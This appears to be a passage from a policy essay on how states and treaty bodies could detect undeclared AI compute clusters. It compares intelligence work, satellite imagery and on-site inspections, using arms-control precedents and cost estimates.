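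The location of a cluster is also useful to anyone who wants to destroy it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Iranian state media said the one in Bahrain was attacked because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The 2026 AI Frontiers article proposes sabotaging chip suppliers and launching cyberattacks on training runs to slow a state that refuses inspections. A state that expects such attacks has a reason to hide its legal clusters too, which would make the illegal ones harder to identify.

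Attacks can also end the cooperation that inspectors depend on. The head of the IAEA (2025) said that the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had led to a complete suspension of inspection work there. Iran then passed a law that placed conditions on its cooperation. The United States objected in its *U.S. Statement* (2025). The IAEA offered to discuss new procedures that took account of Iran's security concerns, as long as they stayed consistent with Iran's existing obligations.

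Even an accurate finding can be hard to use, because sharing it can expose its source. A photograph from inside a secret data hall could convince other governments, but it would also point to the few people who could have taken it. Releasing an intercepted call would show the callers that their line is unsafe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists third parties' difficulty in checking such findings among the main drawbacks of national intelligence. Publishing the raw material doesn't always help them. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted Iraqi conversations to the UN Security Council to support claims about hidden weapons, and those claims turned out to be wrong.

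An accuser can sometimes use evidence that anyone can obtain instead of secret intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists study presents commercial satellite images as an independent check that could support AI agreements, and publishing one reveals nothing about a government's own satellites. An accuser could also give the location privately to a treaty body, whose inspectors would then visit. If they found undeclared chips, those chips would serve as the public evidence, and the informant could stay anonymous.

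The treaty body should probably not do any spying itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that this would expose its members to a new intelligence risk, on top of the spying they already face from other states. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports gave it a better argument for keeping them out.

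### Rules for watching and visiting

Arms control treaties have made some kinds of observation safer for both sides. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately conceal things in ways that impeded them. The START treaties repeated both promises. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further and let the United States ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of missile shelters at certain bases so satellites could see inside.

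Wasil and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI, which would make large clusters easier to find by satellite. But the 1972 treaty covered only observation consistent with international law, which in practice meant satellites and distant sensors, and did not protect spies. It also let each side keep its usual construction practices. Data centres normally have roofs, so a similar clause would not expose the chips. A compute cap could instead require owners to leave cooling equipment and substations visible and to announce large underground construction in advance.

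Inspections can answer questions that observation leaves open, and they cost far less. By the estimate above, a full intelligence investigation of one site costs about $6 million (ten investigators and ten support staff for a year), while an average IAEA verification activity costs about $60,000. A surprise visit to a military site would cost more than routine work at a declared nuclear plant, but even at ten times as much, it would cost a tenth of what the investigation does. The inspected state would also keep control over what else the inspectors saw. If inspectors could visit all 250 follow-up sites each year, intelligence agencies could concentrate on the few where the state refused access.

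The 2026 AI Frontiers article makes the broader case for visits over surveillance. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they would walk the floors, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of computer use. The article argues that this needs no new technology and that rivals could steal most of the secrets anyway. To find hidden projects, the proposal calls for comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips in visible projects, and using satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution.

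Inspectors inside the companies could reduce the need to spy on declared work and notice if engineers or chips went missing. They would learn much less about a military project with its own staff. The proposal also assumes that auditors could confidently count all existing chips. That is doubtful for the tens of millions already sold and for those made in Chinese factories, which might not admit auditors. Intelligence agencies would therefore still have to look for hidden sites.

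### How AI changes intelligence work

AI makes it easier for states that hide clusters to catch spies. Following a well-trained intelligence officer used to require several teams of people and vehicles, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. Mulligan expects cameras, small drones and software that recognises faces and patterns to make this much cheaper. Security services can also store the recordings and search months of an officer's movements once they become suspicious.

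He thinks such surveillance will still have limits. An officer might leave a message in a discarded paper cup. A security service cannot investigate everyone who drops litter, but it can check every cup dropped by someone it already suspects, so officers will depend more on keeping their identity secret. This would affect a compute cap unevenly, because sources would become hardest to meet in the states that watch their populations most closely.

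AI also makes false information easier to produce. A dishonest source can use a language model to invent plausible colleagues and projects, and an image generator to produce photographs. Searchers who receive a picture of a secret data hall will have to confirm it by other means before they act. A state could also flood its telephone network with fake calls. In Mulligan's example, it generates ten for every genuine call of intelligence value, so only one in 11 intercepts that seem valuable would be real. A human source might know which call is real, even without having heard it.

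Lie detection and satellite images can help states find undeclared clusters. Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truthful people with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in practice. Even at 98%, interviews with 1,000 honest employees would produce about 20 false accusations. Cheap satellite images are more dependable. Anyone can now order commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres and analyse them with widely available software, so smaller states could check some American or Chinese claims themselves.

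The CIA is also bringing AI into its analysis. Lawfare reports that in April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said AI "co-workers" would help analysts draft important judgements within a couple of years. The same article warns that an agency will then have to check whether the system is really doing the job it was given, as well as whether its answers are accurate. This matters particularly when looking for undeclared clusters, because an AI system would be helping to decide whether a rival was secretly building AI.

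Automation would not reduce staffing much, despite the large number of images. If software replaced all the image and follow-up analysts in the search under the higher cap, the total staff would fall from about 800 to 700. Most of the remaining staff would be investigating particular sites, where they would have to find people with access and work out whether those people were telling the truth.
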